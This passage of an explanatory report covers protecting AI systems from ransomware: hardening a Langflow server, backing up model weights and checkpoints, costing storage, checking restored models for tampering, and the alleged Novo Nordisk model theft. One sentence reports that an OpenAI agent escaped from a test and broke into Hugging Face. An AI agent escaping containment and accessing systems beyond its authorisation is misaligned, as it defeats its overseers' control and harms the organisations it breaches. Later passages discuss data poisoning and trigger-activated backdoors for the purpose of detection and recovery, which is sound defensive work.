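It then runs Langflow under an ordinary account and makes the model folder read-only. The attacker can still copy the private model but can no longer encrypt it, so the possible cost falls to $200,000. This step depends on the previous one, because an attacker with access to the socket could have changed the folder from the host.

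Next, the company replaces the cloud key with a credential that lasts an hour and can read only the product manuals that Langflow needs. It also sends requests to commercial models through a separate gateway, using a virtual key limited to $200 a day. Two days of abuse now cost at most $400, and the attacker can no longer read the customer contracts. But the gateway holds the real provider key, so the company has one more server to protect.

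Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to install a miner or fetch ransomware. The attacker might still get the manuals and the private model out through Langflow's replies, though a large model would be slow to extract. If the model contains trade secrets, the attacker could then demand money not to publish it.

Finally, the company updates Langflow and puts it behind a private network with its own login, so strangers can no longer reach it. In practice the company should do this first, because it takes perhaps an afternoon and blocks the most common attacks. The other controls still matter if an attacker steals an employee's account or the company installs a tampered package.

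The company might struggle to find these weaknesses by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* describes RAID-AI, a free questionnaire from October 2026 in which teams rate their own protection from zero to five. The questionnaire could prompt useful questions, but it doesn't inspect systems, so someone who doesn't know about the Docker socket could give the company a good score.

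Removing the old cloud key from Langflow does not cancel it. If the server was public for months, somebody may already have a copy and could use it to delete the documents and run up the $200,000 bill until the company cancels the key with its cloud provider.

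## Recovering encrypted models and data

In the July report on ENCFORGE, Clark writes that companies can restore encrypted business files from backups but "often cannot" restore encrypted production models. Clark estimates that rebuilding each model costs $75,000 to $500,000. Help Net Security repeated both statements, and SC Media repeated the estimate.

Finished model weights are ordinary files, so a company that kept a copy out of the attackers' reach can restore them like any other file. Clark recommends keeping offline or unchangeable snapshots of production models, which would be pointless if nobody could restore them. Some companies probably neglect these copies because the files are large and engineers tend to assume they can retrain a model. But Clark gives no figures on how many companies back up their models, and no example of a company that permanently lost one.

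Clark's point about outdated copies is stronger. A backup restores models and data as they were when it was made, so the company has to repeat any later training and data cleaning. Clark suggests this could be weeks or months of work.

### What the rebuilding estimate includes

The estimate covers several training runs of one "representative" fine-tuned model (one that a company has trained further on its own data) at current cloud prices, plus the engineers' time. Clark does not publish the model's size, the number of runs, or the hours and wages behind the figure, so readers cannot check it or adapt it to their own models. The report is also inconsistent about $500,000, which it gives as the top of the range in one place and as an amount that training can exceed in another.

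The cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for training, according to its *AI Cloud pricing*. At that rate, the whole $75,000 would buy about 16,700 hours, or eight GPUs for nearly three months. Many fine-tuning jobs need far less, and a one-day job on eight GPUs would cost $864. Clark acknowledges that the hardware for a single run is fairly cheap, and attributes most of the cost to repeated experiments and labour.

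That describes building a model for the first time. A team that has lost only the weights already knows which settings worked, so it can repeat the successful run and skip the failed ones. The estimate is therefore probably too high for a team that still has its data, code and training records, though it may be too low for one that lost those as well. *Rethinking Ransomware Protection Targets for AI Systems* (Min and Kwak, 2026) lists data labelling, validation, renewed compliance certification and downtime among the further costs of retraining.

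Computing prices also change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius charged $3.85 for the same GPU until October 2026, so the computing part of an estimate made in July would now be about 17% higher there.

### Recovery by type of file

Base weights are the easiest to recover, because a company can usually download a public model again. A 140-gigabyte model takes about 20 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. The company needs to know exactly which version it was using, and publishers sometimes withdraw old versions, so a private copy is useful.

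Fine-tuned weights exist only where the company stored them. Fine-tuning every weight produces a new file as large as the base model. A LoRA adapter is much smaller and easier to copy, but it works properly only with the base model it was trained on. A company that saves the adapter but forgets which base model it used may have to identify the model by trial and error.

Companies without a formal backup should look for stray copies before retraining. An engineer may have the model on a laptop, or a test server may have a compressed version that is slightly less accurate but usable. An inference server that is still running may also have the whole model in memory. Disconnecting it from the network instead of switching it off gives engineers a chance to save the weights, though this may be difficult.

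A checkpoint of unfinished training contains the model's weights and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights. This state includes running averages of earlier adjustments. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints, describes it as essential for restarting. *LLMTailor* (2026) says that without it, training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates. A team left with only the weights therefore has a worse starting point, but it hasn't lost all its progress.

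A company that has the source documents and the embedding model can rebuild a vector index by processing every passage again. It has to use the same embedding model for documents and questions, because different models produce vectors that can't be compared. If that model is no longer available, the company has to process every document again with a new one. If the vector database held the only copy of the text, the company can't rebuild the index.

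Training data can be the hardest loss to repair. A company can export sales records from its main database again, but other data is harder to replace if the company paid experts to label thousands of examples by hand or deleted the original customer messages after using them. A restored model runs without its training data, so losing that data blocks recovery only if the company has no other copy and has also lost the finished weights. Clark writes that storing the training data on the same host blocks recovery "entirely" until the company reconstructs it, but this is true only under those conditions.

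Configuration includes workflows, prompts, access rules and the list of software versions. It takes up little space, but everything else can stop working without it, as the loss of the Nacos settings in JADEPUFFER's first attack illustrates. The company should replace old provider keys and database passwords instead of restoring them, because an intruder has probably copied them. The exception is a key that encrypts stored data. For example, nobody can read the saved credentials in a backup of Langflow's database without Langflow's encryption key. The company needs a separate, protected copy of such a key for as long as it needs the data, and should change the key after recovery.

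These dependencies determine the order of recovery. To restore the chatbot that answered a question about parental leave, the company would first build clean servers and issue new credentials. It would then restore the policy documents and the embedding model, rebuild or restore the index, and load the language model and any adapter. It could usefully test the Langflow workflow only after these steps. Even with a perfect copy of the weights, the company might wait days for the chatbot if nobody had backed up the policies.

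### What copies of a 70-billion-parameter model cost

A parameter is one of a model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights. The usual 16-bit format takes two bytes for each:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

*TierCheck* (2026), another paper on checkpoints, counts 14 bytes per parameter during training with Adam, a common optimizer. Two are for the working weight, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for the two running averages:

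70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 gigabytes

MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, puts a checkpoint of this size at 912 gigabytes. The two figures probably agree, because 980 billion bytes is about 912 gigabytes in the binary units that computers often use.

Storage costs too little to justify leaving finished models without a backup. Backblaze has charged $6.95 per terabyte a month for cloud storage since May 2026, and Wasabi has charged $7.99 since July. At either price, one copy of the finished model costs about a dollar a month, before any minimum charge. Fifty versions would cost about $49 a month at Backblaze's price.

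Unfinished training is more expensive to protect. MLCommons treats 64 processes as a reasonable minimum for training a model of this size. If each process uses one H100, the cluster costs $288 an hour at Nebius' price, or $48,384 a week. The table shows how much computing the company could lose if an attack destroyed everything on the cluster just before the next copy. It assumes the company keeps each copy for two weeks at Backblaze's price.

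| Time between copies | Largest loss of computing | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $48,384 | $14 |
| One day | $6,912 | $95 |
| Six hours | $1,728 | $381 |
| One hour | $288 | $2,288 |

Going from weekly to daily copies costs about $82 more a month and reduces the largest possible loss by about $41,000, so it is worthwhile if the monthly chance of such an attack is above about 0.2%. Going from daily to six-hourly copies pays only if that chance is above about 5%. Hourly copies would never pay for themselves on these figures, because the extra storage costs more each month than it could save in one attack. They would also be impossible over a one-gigabit connection, which takes more than two hours to transfer 980 gigabytes. Counting engineers' wages and the cost of a missed launch date would strengthen the case for frequent copies.

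Smaller checkpoints would help too. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a method that used about 17 times less total checkpoint storage on average than LowDiff, an earlier method, in tests on fine-tuning and similar training. A company using such a method has to copy every piece needed for a full restart, since the latest checkpoint may not contain the whole model.

Most training teams already save checkpoints, mainly in case a machine breaks. MLCommons cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, which had 419 failures in 54 days. Its rule of thumb is to save 20 checkpoints between failures, or one every 9.3 minutes for a cluster of that size. Checkpoints protect very well against a broken GPU, but a training job normally writes them to storage that it can also change or delete, so they offer almost no protection against an intruder who controls the job.

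### Copies that the server cannot delete

An intruder on a server can usually do whatever the server can do. If the server has a credential for deleting old backups, ransomware can use it to delete every backup. JADEPUFFER's agent could apparently have damaged the backups it found in its first attack.

An offline copy is kept on a disk or tape that staff disconnect after each backup. Remote attackers can't reach it, but it is only as recent as the last backup, which a busy team may forget to make. An immutable copy stays online, in storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. In the strictest versions, even the account's administrator can't make that date earlier. The company then can't remove a file uploaded by mistake, even if it contains personal data that the law requires the company to delete.

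Backups are safest when a separate system fetches the files, using a login that the AI server doesn't have. If the server has to send the files, its login should only allow it to add new ones. The storage should also keep earlier versions, because otherwise an intruder could replace the good copy by uploading an encrypted file under the same name.

How long a company keeps old copies also matters. Suppose it keeps only the seven latest nightly copies, and ransomware damages a rarely used model. If nobody notices for a week, damaged copies will have replaced all the good ones. Keeping some monthly copies as well avoids this and costs little for finished weights.

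The company also has to practise restoring the files. MLCommons points out that the cluster does no work while a team loads a checkpoint. At one gigabit per second, reading back the 980-gigabyte checkpoint would leave the 64 GPUs idle for more than two hours, at a cost of about $630.

### Checking restored models for tampering

An intruder who could encrypt a model could also have altered it. Nobody has reported such tampering in the Langflow or LiteLLM attacks, but a company should check restored weights for changes before relying on them.

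The basic check on a restored model is its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file that changes if even one bit of the file does. The company records the hash when it approves the model and calculates it again after restoring the file. If the two match, the file is the one that the company approved. The company stores the recorded hash where the AI server cannot change it, because an intruder could replace both the model and a hash stored beside it.

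For a public model, the company can compare the hash of its download with one it recorded earlier. This check is useful even when the source is reputable. Hugging Face, from which many companies download models, suffered a break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. The intruder was an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

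Min and Kwak argue that checking files is not enough, because a restored model can pass a hash check and still misbehave. This can happen if somebody poisoned the training data before the company recorded the hash, or if the backup was compromised. They propose recording how a model behaves while it is healthy and comparing its behaviour after recovery with that record.

A model restored from backup will behave almost identically if it runs with the same weights, software and settings, so the claim that restoring it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour is slightly overstated. However, an intruder may have changed the prompt, a safety filter or the documents in the index without touching the weights. A behavioural test of the whole system could catch such a change, but a hash of the weights could not.

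A simple version of the test compares the model's scores on a few hundred fixed questions with its scores from before the attack. Small differences are normal, especially on different hardware, but a large drop needs an explanation. The company needs a safe copy of these questions too, and Kelley of Noma Security told SC Media that evaluation data and records of a model's origin belong in a recovery plan. The test may miss a backdoor because, as Min and Kwak note, a model with one can behave normally until it receives a particular trigger, which an ordinary set of questions is unlikely to contain. The best protection against that is a copy from before the intrusion began, if investigators can establish the date.

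Opening a restored file can also be dangerous. Many PyTorch models use pickle, an older Python format whose files can run code when a program loads them. The company should first open such files on an isolated machine with no credentials. SafeTensors files avoid this risk because they store only numbers and a description of them.

### Theft and the Novo Nordisk allegation

Backups let a company keep working after an attack, but they don't stop a thief from keeping a stolen model. The alleged theft of AI models from the drug company Novo Nordisk illustrates this limit, since nobody has reported any encryption.

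On 11 June 2026, Novo Nordisk (2026) announced that intruders had entered a limited number of its internal systems and copied data, including personal data. The company took some systems offline but said its core operations were unaffected. The announcement did not mention AI models.

That claim came from FulcrumSec, an extortion group. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026), the group said it had spent more than two months in Novo Nordisk's networks and taken over a terabyte of data, including internal information about AI models. It had demanded $25 million, and said it was considering selling the data privately after the company refused to pay. Reuters could not immediately verify the data, but a researcher who follows the group said its claims are usually genuine.

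Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* reports that FulcrumSec then published 264 gigabytes of the alleged data. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* describes a later release, which the group claimed included 30 models and 70 datasets that Novo Nordisk had kept on Hugging Face. The group said it had decided to publish them for free despite interest from Chinese buyers.

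Novo Nordisk has confirmed a data theft, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the models are genuine or that the company trained them itself. FulcrumSec also claims that it got in with secrets that Novo Nordisk had left in the code of two websites. If so, the attackers did not need a flaw in an AI platform.

Even if every claim is true, Novo Nordisk may still have all its models. The harm would be that competitors could use them, which a backup cannot reverse. Careless backups can make theft easier, because they collect a company's most valuable files in one place. A company should therefore encrypt its backups, keep the key elsewhere, and restrict who can read them as well as who can delete them.

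### The RAID-AI questionnaire

RAID-AI deals with ransomware attacks on AI systems, whether or not the attackers use AI. Behnaz Karimi spent two years developing it with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu. The two co-lead a project on AI component inventories at OWASP, a software security organisation.

Security teams use RAID-AI to rate general controls, such as recovery, staff training and the protection of sensitive data, and controls specific to an AI system's data, tools and running software. It relates the controls to two voluntary US government security frameworks and produces a report of the weakest areas. Karimi recommends that managers, engineers and AI security specialists fill in RAID-AI together. This seems sensible, because the person who knows the backup schedule may not know which files a model needs.

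Karimi told Infosecurity Magazine that ransomware attacks on AI systems are slowly starting to happen. The article gives two examples, a 2025 report about ransomware groups poisoning data and the alleged Novo Nordisk theft. A company with good backups could still be vulnerable to both, so a high rating for recovery does not mean it is protected against theft or tampering.

The ratings are the users' own judgments, so nobody has to upload confidential documents. But a team can give itself a four out of five for backups it has never tried to restore. Before choosing a number, the team could give the backups and an empty server to an engineer who did not build the original system, and measure how long the engineer takes to get a correct answer from the restored model.
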